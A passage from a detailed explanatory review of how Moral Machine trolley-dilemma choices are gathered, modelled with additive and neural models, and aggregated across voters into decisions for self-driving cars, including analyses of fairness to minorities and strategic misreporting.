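| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 41.2% | 89.5% |

The three samples differ, and the last is small, so wording may not explain all of the change. Still, a model that learns to favour women from Moral Machine choices has learned a preference that most respondents reject when given the option. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, however, 58.8 per cent wanted to save the young even when offered an impartial rule, so at least part of the Moral Machine's age preference seems to reflect a real opinion about how cars should behave.

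### What people choose when the harm is real

A visitor who clicks on a picture is making a hypothetical choice. To test whether hypothetical answers match behaviour, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students at Ghent University a trolley-style choice that the students believed was real. In the laboratory, each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks.

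192 students faced the cages, and another 83 read a description of the situation and said what they would do. Those who only read about it were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone. The students in the laboratory had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. Their approval of sacrificing one to save several did not predict whether they pressed the button, though it predicted how much doubt and discomfort they felt. In the hypothetical group, by contrast, those who favoured judging by outcomes were more likely to say they would press it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*. But that group answered the mouse question straight after the ten dilemmas, which may have made their answers more consistent.

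The study drew four critical commentaries, and Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) answered them. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object that the experiment did not ask the students for a moral judgement about the choice they faced. A person can press a button while believing it is wrong. They also note that they had already compared real and hypothetical trolley problems, with children's meals at stake. Bialek (2019) rejects the view that researchers can learn little about real choices from hypothetical ones. Bostyn had not made that claim. He said the dilemmas measure something closely related to real moral thinking and that research on hypothetical judgement is still crucial.

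The ten dilemmas also had human victims while the laboratory choice had mice, and people may apply different rules to the two. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, a later experiment, removed that difference by having 438 participants decide whether to let two people receive a painful electric shock or to shock a third person instead. The recipients were working with the experimenters, but the shocks were real. This time, answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas did predict behaviour, and *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later account that adds a second study, describes the relationship as moderate. Neither the participant's distance from the recipients nor the recipients' gender had a significant effect. This experiment is a closer test for trolley data because the victims were people throughout, although a minor shock is much less serious than death.

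Researchers can simulate deaths in virtual reality, where participants see the trolley coming and act with their own hands. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, 26 of them empirical. Participants were generally more likely to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than on paper, as these experiments from the review show.

| Dilemma | Participants | Sacrificed the one in virtual reality | Endorsed it in text |
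|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Trolley | 60 | 82% | 76.7% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 62 | 63.3% | 10% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 30.8% |

The gap is in the same direction as in the mouse study, but its size varies widely. In some of these experiments, participants acted in virtual reality but judged on paper whether an action was acceptable, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between doing something and approving of it. Participants in a headset also know that nobody will be hurt, so their choice is more vivid but still hypothetical.

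For driving, the evidence is mixed. One pair of experiments, with 85 and 93 participants, found that it made little difference whether people saw a driving dilemma in a headset or on a screen, and whether they saw it as a lifelike scene or as text. Time pressure made them less likely to minimise harm. In another study, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they could steer either towards five pedestrians or towards none, only 62.5 per cent avoided the five. The others presumably ran out of time rather than choosing to hit the pedestrians, so a machine trained on such reactions would learn from people's slowness as well as their values.

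The Moral Machine asks what the car should do, so its answers aren't wrong just because respondents would act differently at the wheel. A calm judgement may be a better guide than behaviour for software written in advance. But people might judge differently once the consequences are real. Awad and colleagues accepted in their manuscript that preferences may change after self-driving cars begin to make such decisions and identifiable people die, and they offered their data as a baseline for measuring any change.

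### Answering the same question twice

An answer is a poor record of what a respondent values if that person would choose differently the next day. Researchers can't use the Moral Machine dataset to measure how often this happens, because the site drew from millions of possible scenarios and visitors almost never saw the same one twice.

Awad and colleagues checked whether the average effects depended on a scenario's place in the session and found that they did not. But averages can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people spare the girl. When everyone answers again, 100 of those 600 no longer spare her, and 100 of the other 400 now do. The total is still 600, but a fifth of the respondents have changed their answer.

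The most direct evidence that people's moral choices are unstable comes from kidney allocation rather than trolley problems. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. They changed their answers to controversial cases around 10 to 18 per cent of the time, more often when decisions were slow or difficult.

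Kidney questions resemble trolley data in that respondents choose between two people described by a short list of features, so answers to the Moral Machine are probably somewhat unstable too, mainly in close cases. The percentages may not carry over, because giving someone a kidney differs from steering a car into someone, and the kidney questions have no equivalent to staying on course. The Moral Machine's visitors were also playing an online game, often with unfamiliar drawings, so their answers could be less stable than those of people in a study. Choices between humans and pets are probably much more stable.

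People can change their answers without making a mistake. The participants who could shock real people faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched the second time. Their main reason was to share the harm more fairly, because the person or people they had exposed to the first shock had already suffered. They may have followed one principle in both rounds. If a dataset recorded each choice separately, their answers would look inconsistent, and a model trained on it could not learn the principle.

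### Checks for the next dataset

A dataset builder can measure most of these distortions with modest effort, and the easiest way to start is to repeat a question. With a fourteenth scenario that repeated an earlier one with left and right swapped, the Moral Machine could have collected up to 2.86 million pairs of answers, one for each completed session. Such repeats would catch careless clicking, which matters because more than a fifth of Bigman and Gray's first sample failed an attention check. To detect real changes of mind, the builder also has to bring some respondents back days later, when they are less likely to remember what they chose.

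To measure the effect of the forced choice, the builder can give a random subset of respondents a third option. It should name a rule that a car could follow and mention the deaths as plainly as the other two options do. "Unsure" needs a separate button, since someone who wants equal treatment is not undecided. Comparing respondents who had the third option with those who didn't then shows which preferences remain when people can decline to express one.

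Self-selection is harder to fix. In a probability sample, researchers draw people from a whole population, and everyone has a known chance of being picked. Bigman and Gray's panels, though balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, consisted of people who had signed up to answer surveys. Awad and colleagues argue that testing nine features on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be close to impossible. A builder could instead ask a probability sample in one country about a small set of the same scenarios and compare the answers with the volunteers'. With 2,000 independent answers to a question, the margin of error is about two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious bias in the larger dataset.

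Finally, the builder can ask some respondents why they chose as they did. In the experiment with human recipients, the participants' explanations distinguished fairness from fickleness. A short explanation could likewise show whether someone spared a girl because of her age or because she had a green light. Explanations need some caution because, as Pucci and Gagliardi note, an influential psychological theory holds that people often reach moral judgements by intuition and find the reasons afterwards.

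## Fitting a model to the choices

The simplest summary of people's answers to the Moral Machine is a list of nine numbers, one for each feature the site varied. Awad and colleagues computed them with conjoint analysis, a survey technique in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. The researcher then works out how much each difference affects their choices on average.

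### The average effect of a feature

For age, the average effect is the probability that respondents spare the younger characters minus the probability that they spare the older ones, averaged over everything else that varied. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares chatbots with the site's visitors, defines the average effect as the average change in the probability of a choice when one feature changes and the others stay the same.

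One pair of characters is enough to show the calculation. Agrawal and colleagues list how often respondents spared a boy rather than an old man when both were on foot:

| | Boy crossing legally | No signal | Boy crossing illegally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car heading for the boy | 88% | 83% | 64% |
| Car heading for the old man | 93% | 93% | 72% |

The six figures average 82 per cent. That leaves 18 per cent for the old man, so the average effect for this pair is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Awad and colleagues report an effect of 0.49 across all the age scenarios, which also include adults, larger groups and passengers.

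The other two strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Respondents also favoured women, fit people and executives, though less strongly, and had only weak preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Awad and colleagues also compared single characters, and found that a lone girl's probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than a lone adult's. This figure compares how each fared against whoever was on the other side, not against each other, so it is not on the same scale as the 0.49.

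*ConjointNet* (2025) notes that conjoint analysis requires a fully randomised design, which the Moral Machine did not have. For example, the published counts show that when a child faced an old person and there was a signal, the one in the car's path had the red light in 61 per cent of the answers. In a raw count, some of the respondents' dislike of jaywalking would therefore look like a preference for staying on course. Giving the six situations equal weight, as above, avoids this.

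Even a well-estimated average gives little information about a particular scenario. In the table, the boy's chances range from 64 to 93 per cent. To predict what people do when features conflict, a researcher needs a model that combines them.

### Adding up the weights

The standard choice is an additive model like the one Noothigattu and colleagues use, in which a side's value is the weighted sum of its characters:

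V = Σ uᵢnᵢ,

where uᵢ is the weight for type i and nᵢ is the number of such characters. The probability that a respondent saves the left side is

P(left) = e^V(left) / (e^V(left) + e^V(right)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^V(left) gives

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(left) − V(right))),

which is the logistic function of the difference in value. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. The economist Daniel McFadden showed in the 1970s that the same formula follows if people share a set of weights but vary randomly around it in a particular way.

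Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. The weights therefore depend on how consistently people chose as well as on what they preferred. If half the visitors had clicked at random, all the weights would have been closer to zero, even if the other visitors' preferences had stayed the same.

Agrawal and colleagues added two rules to the sum of lives: a penalty if saving a side requires the car to swerve, and another if the people on that side are crossing illegally. This model has 22 weights, one for each of the 20 characters and one for each rule.

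Their supplement does not print those 22 weights, but it does print weights for two more complicated models. One of these, the refined model, gives a man a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333. These two weights are easy to misread on their own, because a separate term for humans against animals adds another 1.034 in the man's favour. When a man is in the car's path, a dog is on the other side and there is no signal, the two character weights alone give the man a 50 per cent chance of being spared. All the relevant terms together total 1.441, which gives him an 81 per cent chance, and 79 per cent of respondents spared him.

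The other list is closer to the plain model. It comes from an automatic procedure that started with the same 22 features and all their two- and three-way combinations, then discarded those that made no clear difference. If we leave out the roughly 160 combinations that remained, the other weights give a reasonable approximation for the scenario encoded earlier, in which the car is heading for a girl, an old woman and a dog.

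| | Stay: saves the woman, baby and dog | Swerve: saves the girl, old woman and dog |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.865 + 1.034 + 0.152 = 2.051 | 1.291 + 0.365 + 0.152 = 1.808 |
| Crossing legally rather than illegally | + 0.950 | 0 |
| Having to swerve | 0 | − 0.274 |
| Total | 3.001 | 1.534 |

The difference is 1.467, so the model predicts that 81 per cent of respondents would stay on course. Most of the difference comes from the traffic light. The characters account for only 0.243, which on its own would give 56 per cent.

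### How well the models predict

Agrawal and colleagues fitted their models to 15.2 million answers about pedestrians. They trained each model on about 80 per cent of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. Because they split the data by scenario rather than by answer, a model could not score well by memorising what people had said about the same case. Held-out accuracy is the share of test-set answers that the model predicts correctly.

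| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two rules alone | 63.0% |
| Summed lives alone | 71.9% |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Both, plus the generator's six dimensions | 76.0% |
| Refined model (more than 200 features) | 76.8% |
| Neural network (more than 3,000 weights) | 76.8% |
| Lookup table, scored on its own data | 80.4% |

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the work, also tested a model that gave every character the same weight. On a somewhat smaller set of 12.5 million answers, that model scored 57.1 per cent, not much better than chance, because in most scenarios the two groups are the same size and the number of characters doesn't distinguish them. The paper also found that neural networks outperformed the additive models only with more than about 100,000 answers.

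No model can approach 100 per cent accuracy, because people disagree. If 70 per cent of respondents would stay on course in some scenario, a model given only the scenario can be right at most 70 per cent of the time, by always predicting "stay". The lookup table is an attempt to estimate this limit by recording the majority answer to each scenario and predicting that.

But the table's score is inflated because it is tested on the same answers it was built from. In a scenario with only one answer, it is always right. If a scenario has two answers and people in general split 70 to 30 on it, the two answers match 58 per cent of the time. The table scores 100 per cent when they match and 50 per cent when they don't, so its expected score is 79 per cent, although no model can expect to score above 70 per cent on new answers. The ceiling for the whole dataset is therefore probably below 80.4 per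 cent, and the best models are closer to it than to the table's score.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it depends only on which side of 50 per cent a prediction falls. A more demanding test compares the predicted share of respondents who chose each side with the actual share. Agrawal and colleagues plotted one against the other for the neural network and fitted a straight line to the points. It passed almost exactly through the origin, and its slope was 1.003, where perfect predictions would give 1. On average, then, when the network predicted that 70 per cent of people would save a side, about 70 per cent did.

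### Finding what the simple model misses

The 22-weight model made some obvious errors. When the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally, the model predicted that 41 per cent of respondents would save the woman, but 78 per cent did. The penalties for jaywalking and swerving together outweighed the difference between the weights for a pregnant woman and a cat. The model also predicted that 42 per cent would spare a man in the car's path over a boy, but only 11 per cent did.

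Errors like these can guide a researcher to missing features, but the largest errors in a huge dataset are often faults in the data. Write f for the true share of people who would choose a side, g for the model's prediction, and σ² for the variance of the noise in the recorded answers. The average squared error against the data is then

average of (f − g)² + σ².

The second term does not depend on the model, and among millions of scenarios, some will have very large noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for scenarios where the simple model disagreed most with the neural network, using the network as a less noisy stand-in for f.

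The models' worst mismatch with the raw data is a scenario in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the raw data, 99.4 per cent of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The additive model predicted 11.5 per cent and the neural network 16.8 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar scenarios, and in each, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of respondents chose to kill the humans.

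They call the odd result noise, but sampling error could not produce it. If about one person in five would kill the humans, a sample of 649 independent people would almost never give a figure of 99.4 per cent. Automated clicking or a recording fault is more likely. The supplement lists another scenario in which none of the 1,124 answers was to kill the group on the left, although the network predicted that 44 per cent would be. Some later users of the data clean it first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, screens out bots.

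Agrawal and colleagues found the extra features described earlier, including the one for criminals against animals, by comparing models with each other. They checked the effect behind that feature in a new experiment, one of three that drew on 2,086 paid online participants. People chose whether to save a dog or a man, who was a criminal, homeless, old or ordinary. They saved the criminal less often than the other men in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

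The effect was larger among Moral Machine visitors than among paid participants. When the choice was between a human and a dog, with no signal and the car heading for the human, the visitors saved the criminal 44 per cent of the time and the ordinary man 79 per cent. The paid participants saved them 68 and 85 per cent of the time. Only the visitors saved the dog more often than the criminal.

Another check is harder to interpret. In the Moral Machine data, people spared a jaywalking child less often if an adult was jaywalking too. Agrawal and colleagues report that the experiment confirmed this, with three of four tests statistically significant. Yet in their table of results, participants spared the child's side more often when an adult was there. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect was reversed in the experiment.

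### A transformer on the same choices

Goel and colleagues' 2026 transformer has about 104,000 parameters and reached 77.1 per cent accuracy on 1.7 million held-out scenarios. A slightly larger version reached 77.5 per cent. The earlier neural network reached 76.8 per cent, but a gap of less than one point could easily come from differences between the tests, since one covered only survey respondents and the other only pedestrian scenarios.

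To see what the transformer had learned, Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial scenarios and measured how much each character's presence changed the model's output, adjusting for group size. A pregnant woman raised the probability of saving a side by 0.12 and a baby by 0.11. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06 and a cat by 0.05.

Each figure is an average over many mixed groups, with the same drawback as the average effects above, so the figures do not mean that the model would save a cat rather than an old woman. In the Moral Machine data, 67 per cent of people saved a jaywalking old woman rather than a cat that was crossing legally, even though the car had to swerve to save her.

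Goel and colleagues also extracted a single weight for each character from the trained transformer and scored real scenarios by adding the weights. The sums matched the transformer's choices 92 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for always picking the more common side, so the transformer mostly behaves like an additive model despite its flexibility.

### Thirteen answers and two dozen weights

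All these models describe an average respondent. Fitting one to a single person is much harder, because a full session has only 13 scenarios and the average visitor answered about 17. Noothigattu and colleagues' encoding has 23 features, so there are more weights than answers, and many different sets of weights fit equally well. A model with 23 free weights could usually reproduce all 13 answers even if someone clicked at random, so a perfect fit is almost no evidence of that person's values.

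Kim and colleagues deal with this by pooling information in a hierarchical model. They assume that the people in a group, such as a country, have different weights that cluster around a group average:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ).

Here wᵢ is one person's list of weights, w_group is the group's average list, and Σ describes how much people vary and which weights are correlated. The model estimates all of these at once. If people who value babies highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, one answer about a baby changes the estimates of both weights.

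A simplified example with one weight shows the effect of pooling. Suppose the group's average weight for youth is 1, with a variance of 0.25 between people. One respondent's answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 3, but with so few answers the variance of the error is 4. The best estimate weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

(4 × 1 + 0.25 × 3) / (4 + 0.25) = 1.12.

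The respondent's own answers have moved the estimate only slightly away from the group average. With hundreds of answers, the error would shrink and the estimate would depend mostly on their own choices.

To test the hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues sampled between 4 and 128 respondents at a time, trained it on each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with two models that gave everyone the same weights and a third that treated each person separately. The hierarchical model improved as the number of respondents grew, but the third model did not because it doesn't learn from other people's answers.

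In a sample of 1,727 Americans, respondents also took longer to decide in scenarios where the hierarchical model's prediction was close to 50 per cent. The model was fitted to their choices, not their response times, so this is independent evidence that it captured which cases people found difficult.

Pooling misrepresents people with unusual views. If most people in a country favour the young, the model's estimate for a respondent who doesn't will be closer to the country's average than their answers are. This matters if the estimates are later used to represent individuals, for instance as voters in a scheme that averages people's weights.

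Other researchers work around the shortage by changing whom they model. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one list of 24 weights for each of 137 countries, which treats each country as a single voter and leaves out disagreement within it. *Algorithmic Impact* keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 answers. That is enough data to fit weights for each person, but these people are not typical visitors, because they played at least eight sessions.

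### Learning from a few dozen cases

Some projects work with far fewer examples. For *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) surveyed people about a trolley heading for one of six possible victims: one person, five people, 100 people, a pet, a best friend or the respondent's family. A different one of the six was on the side track, giving 30 contexts. Respondents could do nothing, flip a switch (which worked 60 per cent of the time), push whoever was on the side track into the trolley's path (80 per cent), or sacrifice themselves.

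The survey produced 360 records, or 12 per context. Hammond and Belle made up for the small number by building logical rules into the model, such as the rule that nobody can be on both tracks. The rules left 180 of the more than eight million combinations of the model's 23 yes-or-no variables. This model fitted held-out records better than one without the rules, because it did not have to learn from the data which situations are impossible.

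In all 30 contexts, the model's most likely action was the one most respondents had chosen. Because the model was fitted to the same survey, this shows that it can summarise the answers, but not that it could predict choices in a new context, such as one with a colleague on the track.

The model can also calculate blame, using a definition that Hammond and Belle took from other researchers. Blame depends on how much the action raised the chance of a bad outcome compared with the alternative, and it is reduced if the alternative had serious drawbacks. Suppose someone diverts the trolley without knowing whether the people on the side track are their family. When the chance that they are rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for the family's deaths rises from 0.264 to 0.554. This is sensible but follows largely from the definition. Hammond and Belle did not ask their respondents how much blame anyone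 deserved.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving system on 200 imagined collisions, each described by 40 numbers. The car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two students with no training in ethics compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethical. A reward model learned from these comparisons to score actions. It used the same logistic formula as the additive model, in which a larger gap between two actions' scores makes a rater more likely to prefer the higher-scoring action. The driving system then learned to choose actions with high scores.

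The researchers used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing, and counted a choice as correct if it led to the fewest pedestrian deaths. The system got 17 of the 40 test scenarios right, or 42.5 per cent. Always swerving left would have been correct in half of the 200 scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the system directly, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. That figure comes from a training curve and can't be a score on the test set, where accuracy can only be a multiple of 2.5 per cent.

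Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising deaths and that the system faithfully learned this preference. A simpler explanation may be that the reward model learned badly from two raters and 160 training scenarios. The system trained on human feedback never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although it did swerve right, and it is hard to think of a moral view that would rule out only one direction. Mbrice and colleagues themselves report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings. They also accept that the findings describe these two raters, not people in general.

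Guarini's network, by contrast, learned from only 59 cases of killing and letting die. Two features of the training made this possible. Guarini chose the labels, so they followed a consistent pattern, whereas Moral Machine respondents often contradict one another. The network also received a label after each phrase of a case, so 59 cases provided many more than 59 corrections. Some versions could not learn at all when they received a label only at the end of each case.

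In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini examined how the trained network represented a case modelled on abortion after rape. In the case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classed this as impermissible, as it had been trained to do. But by a statistical measure of distance, its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones. Most of the case's features had appeared in permissible cases, and only the killing led the network to class it as impermissible.

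Guarini interprets this in terms of contributory standards, which are moral considerations that count for or against an action but can be outweighed. The weights in an additive model work similarly. Guarini suggests that this kind of closeness could help explain why people sometimes change their minds when they notice that a case they condemn resembles one they accept. But the network cannot reconsider its own answer, because it has no process for detecting the resemblance and checking whether the difference in labels is justified.

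### What accuracy measures

High held-out accuracy on the Moral Machine data shows that a model has learned regularities in people's choices that carry over to new scenarios from the same generator. It also shows that a fairly simple trade-off between lives and rules accounts for most of what is predictable in the answers.

Accuracy weights every error equally, however serious. The refined model was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the model with 22 weights, a difference of about 180,000 of the 15.2 million answers. But only the simpler model wrongly predicted that most people would let a jaywalking pregnant woman die to save a cat. If a car used that model to decide whom to hit, this error would matter far more than a wrong prediction about two equally matched groups.

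Models with the same accuracy can also make different predictions about the same scenario. The refined model and the neural network both scored 76.8 per cent, but in one scenario the refined model predicted that 56 per cent of people would kill the group on the left, and the network predicted 28 per cent. The actual figure was 27 per cent.

A model's accuracy measures how well it agrees with respondents, whether or not their preferences are defensible. Moral Machine respondents strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The German ethics commission's rules also put human life before animal life, but they leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and they prohibit distinctions based on age. A model becomes more accurate by learning any of the three preferences, including the prohibited one for the young.

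## Combining many people's answers, and whether the result can count as right

Even with a perfect model of every respondent, a self-driving car would need a way to turn more than a million lists of weights into one decision. Noothigattu and colleagues devised a method for doing this and built a working version from 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. Philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing on a set that a programmer could use, so the researchers proposed using society's combined opinion instead.

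### Four steps from answers to a decision

The method works like this:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes from many people, whom the researchers call voters.
2. Learn a separate list of weights for each voter.
3. Average the lists, feature by feature, into a single list.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, score each outcome with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest score.

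A car has only a split second to act, so the first three steps happen in advance. The fourth applies only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

The second step fits an additive model to each voter's choices. The model converts score differences into probabilities with the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic function, so an option that scores 1 point higher than the other has an 84 per cent chance of being chosen, rather than 73 per cent.

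An invented example with three voters shows what averaging does. A car must hit either a child crossing illegally or an adult crossing legally. The choice depends on only two weights, the extra value of a child and the value of crossing legally.

| | Child | Crossing legally | Who is spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 2 | the adult |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 2 | the adult |
| Voter 3 | 6 | 1 | the child |
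| Average | 2.67 | 1.67 | the child |

Two of the three voters would spare the adult, but averaging the weights favors sparing the child because the third voter's weight for children is so large. Unlike a simple vote, averaging accounts for how strongly people feel. But large weights can also come from consistent answers. If a set of weights reproduces all of someone's choices, doubling every weight makes those choices even more probable, so the answers alone put no upper limit on the weights. Such a perfect fit must be common with 23 features and about 14 answers per voter. The software then has to set the limit, which affects how much each voter counts in the average.

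Noothigattu and colleagues also proved a theorem about voting rules. They treat the averaged model as an imaginary population whose members vary randomly around the averaged weights. For this population, any voting rule that treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support would accept the outcome with the highest score. Most familiar rules meet both conditions, so the choice among them would not matter for the imaginary population. The theorem doesn't cover the real voters, and in the example above, a majority vote among the three of them gives the opposite answer.

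Averaging people's weights makes the decisions more consistent. Under the Borda count, a common rule for ranked votes, a ballot with five options gives 0 points to the last, 1 to the next, and so on up to 4 for the first. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. For each pair of opposing ballots, x gets 6 points and y gets 5, so x wins. If u and v then become unavailable, y beats x by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind. With averaged weights, each outcome has a fixed score, so removing a losing option never changes the winner.

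### What the 98.2 per cent measures

The paper reports an accuracy of 98.2 per cent on the Moral Machine data, meaning how often its averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote between two options. For each of 3,000 test dilemmas, the researchers drew voters at random, used each voter's fitted model to generate a vote, and counted the votes. With ten options, the averaged model picked the same winner 95.1 per cent of the time.

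The test therefore compares a set of models with their own average and uses no human answers. If someone had misread the data file and treated the characters each respondent sacrificed as the ones they spared, every weight would change sign and both the averaged model and the vote would reverse, but the agreement would still be 98.2 per cent. The figure shows that averaging loses little information compared with a vote among the models, but not that the models describe the voters or that the decisions are good.

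Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not test the whole system on real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would choose together. Instead, they tested the learning step on artificial voters with known weights. With 20 voters and 10 features, the learned models picked the right group winner out of five options 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent after 100. With 20 features, accuracy after 30 comparisons fell to 74.6 per cent. The Moral Machine data have more features and fewer than half as many comparisons per voter, which the researchers acknowledge may be too few for accurate models of individuals.

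They expect averaging to cancel much of the noise, and with more than a million voters, it probably does cancel much of the random error. They also describe a related project in which a few dozen people connected with a food charity in Pittsburgh helped decide which organisations should receive donations. Many of them made as many as 100 comparisons, and models of them predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

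### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how a minority fares under this system. They imagined a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights. Each group's weights can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each feature. Only the arrow's direction affects which outcome scores higher, so the angle between the two arrows measures disagreement. The groups agree about every scenario at 0 degrees and about none at 180 degrees. If the scenarios vary evenly in all directions, groups at 90 degrees disagree about half of them.

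The average lies somewhere between the two arrows, and the minority wins the disputes in which the average sides with it:

share of disputes won = (angle between majority and average) / (angle between majority and minority).

Suppose the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population and its weights point 90 degrees from the majority's. If the majority's arrow has length 1 along the horizontal axis and the minority's has length 1 along the vertical axis, the average is 0.7 across and 0.3 up, which is 23.2 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or about 26 per cent.

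The more the minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller the share of disputes it wins. At 30 degrees, the groups disagree about one scenario in six, and the minority wins almost 30 per cent of those disputes. At 150 degrees, they disagree about five in six, and the minority's arrow partly cancels the majority's. The average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.866 = 0.44 across and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 up, at an angle of 18.8 degrees, so the minority wins only 18.8/150 of the disputes, or about 13 per cent.

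Averaging is unfair to the minority here if 30 per cent of the people should get their way in 30 per cent of the disputes. It still gives them more than a majority vote on each scenario, where they would lose every dispute. In the 90-degree case, averaging and voting would give different answers in 13 per cent of all scenarios. For the models of Moral Machine voters, the difference was less than 2 per cent, which suggests that the voters do not split neatly into two such blocs. Noise in the voter models could also explain the small difference, because it makes the two methods' results more similar.

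### When people misreport their preferences

The figures above assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues also asked what happens if people report whatever weights serve them best. In the 90-degree case, the majority can cancel the minority's influence by tilting its reported arrow 25.4 degrees away from the minority's. The majority then contributes 0.63 across and 0.3 down. The minority's 0.3 up cancels the downward part, so the average points exactly in the majority's true direction and the minority now loses every dispute.

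The minority can also gain by misreporting. When the groups are 150 degrees apart and the majority is honest, the minority can raise its share of the victories from about 13 to 17 per cent by reporting weights at 115 degrees. But the majority can always respond, and Feffer and colleagues proved that it wins every dispute if the groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report. For a 30 per cent minority, an equilibrium exists only when the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, at least one group can always gain by changing its report. The groups don't have to organise to misreport, because each member gains from the same misreport, as long as people know how large the groups are and which way the average points.

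Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, since their answers weren't going to determine how any car behaved. They would have a reason if a carmaker or a government announced that it would use their answers.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to lie in this two-group case. It also removes the minority's influence, because when 70 per cent of people share weights, the median is always the majority's value. Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and uses that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30 per cent minority can expect to win 30 per cent of disputes. Economists have objected that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

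*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that a single model can imitate this lottery by choosing partly at random. Each person gets the same expected benefit as under the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes. The paper also shows that if a few people care enormously about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, random dictatorship usually follows the mild preference, and total benefit can fall arbitrarily far below the best possible level. In the four datasets the researchers examined, including the Moral Machine, preferences were less extreme and the loss was limited.

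### Giving minorities a share, a floor or a veto

A designer can also guarantee a minority its share of the decisions without a lottery. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study long series of decisions in which every voter approves one or more options each round. The basic requirement is that a group with 30 per cent of the voters, whose members always approve an option in common, should get its way in about 30 per cent of the decisions.

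One rule that meets this requirement, Sequential Phragmén, treats each decision as a load shared by the voters who approved it. In each round, it picks the option that keeps the highest individual total as low as possible. Suppose seven voters always want to spare the child and three always want to spare the adult. Sparing a child adds 1/7 to the total of each of the seven, and sparing an adult adds 1/3 to the total of each of the three. The seven win the first two rounds, which brings their totals to 2/7. A third win would raise them to 3/7, which is more than 1/3, so the three win the third round. After ten rounds, the seven have won seven times and the three have won three times. The rule can be applied without knowing future dilemmas, which matters for cars because crashes happen one at a time.

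Chandak and colleagues tested several such rules on Moral Machine data. They fitted a model to each of 197 countries, counted each model's output as a vote, and ran 100 rounds with 100 options each. For comparison, they trained a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. In 84 per cent of rounds, the combined model chose the same option as a vote in which the most-approved option wins, so equal amounts of training data had not produced a proportional compromise. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off.

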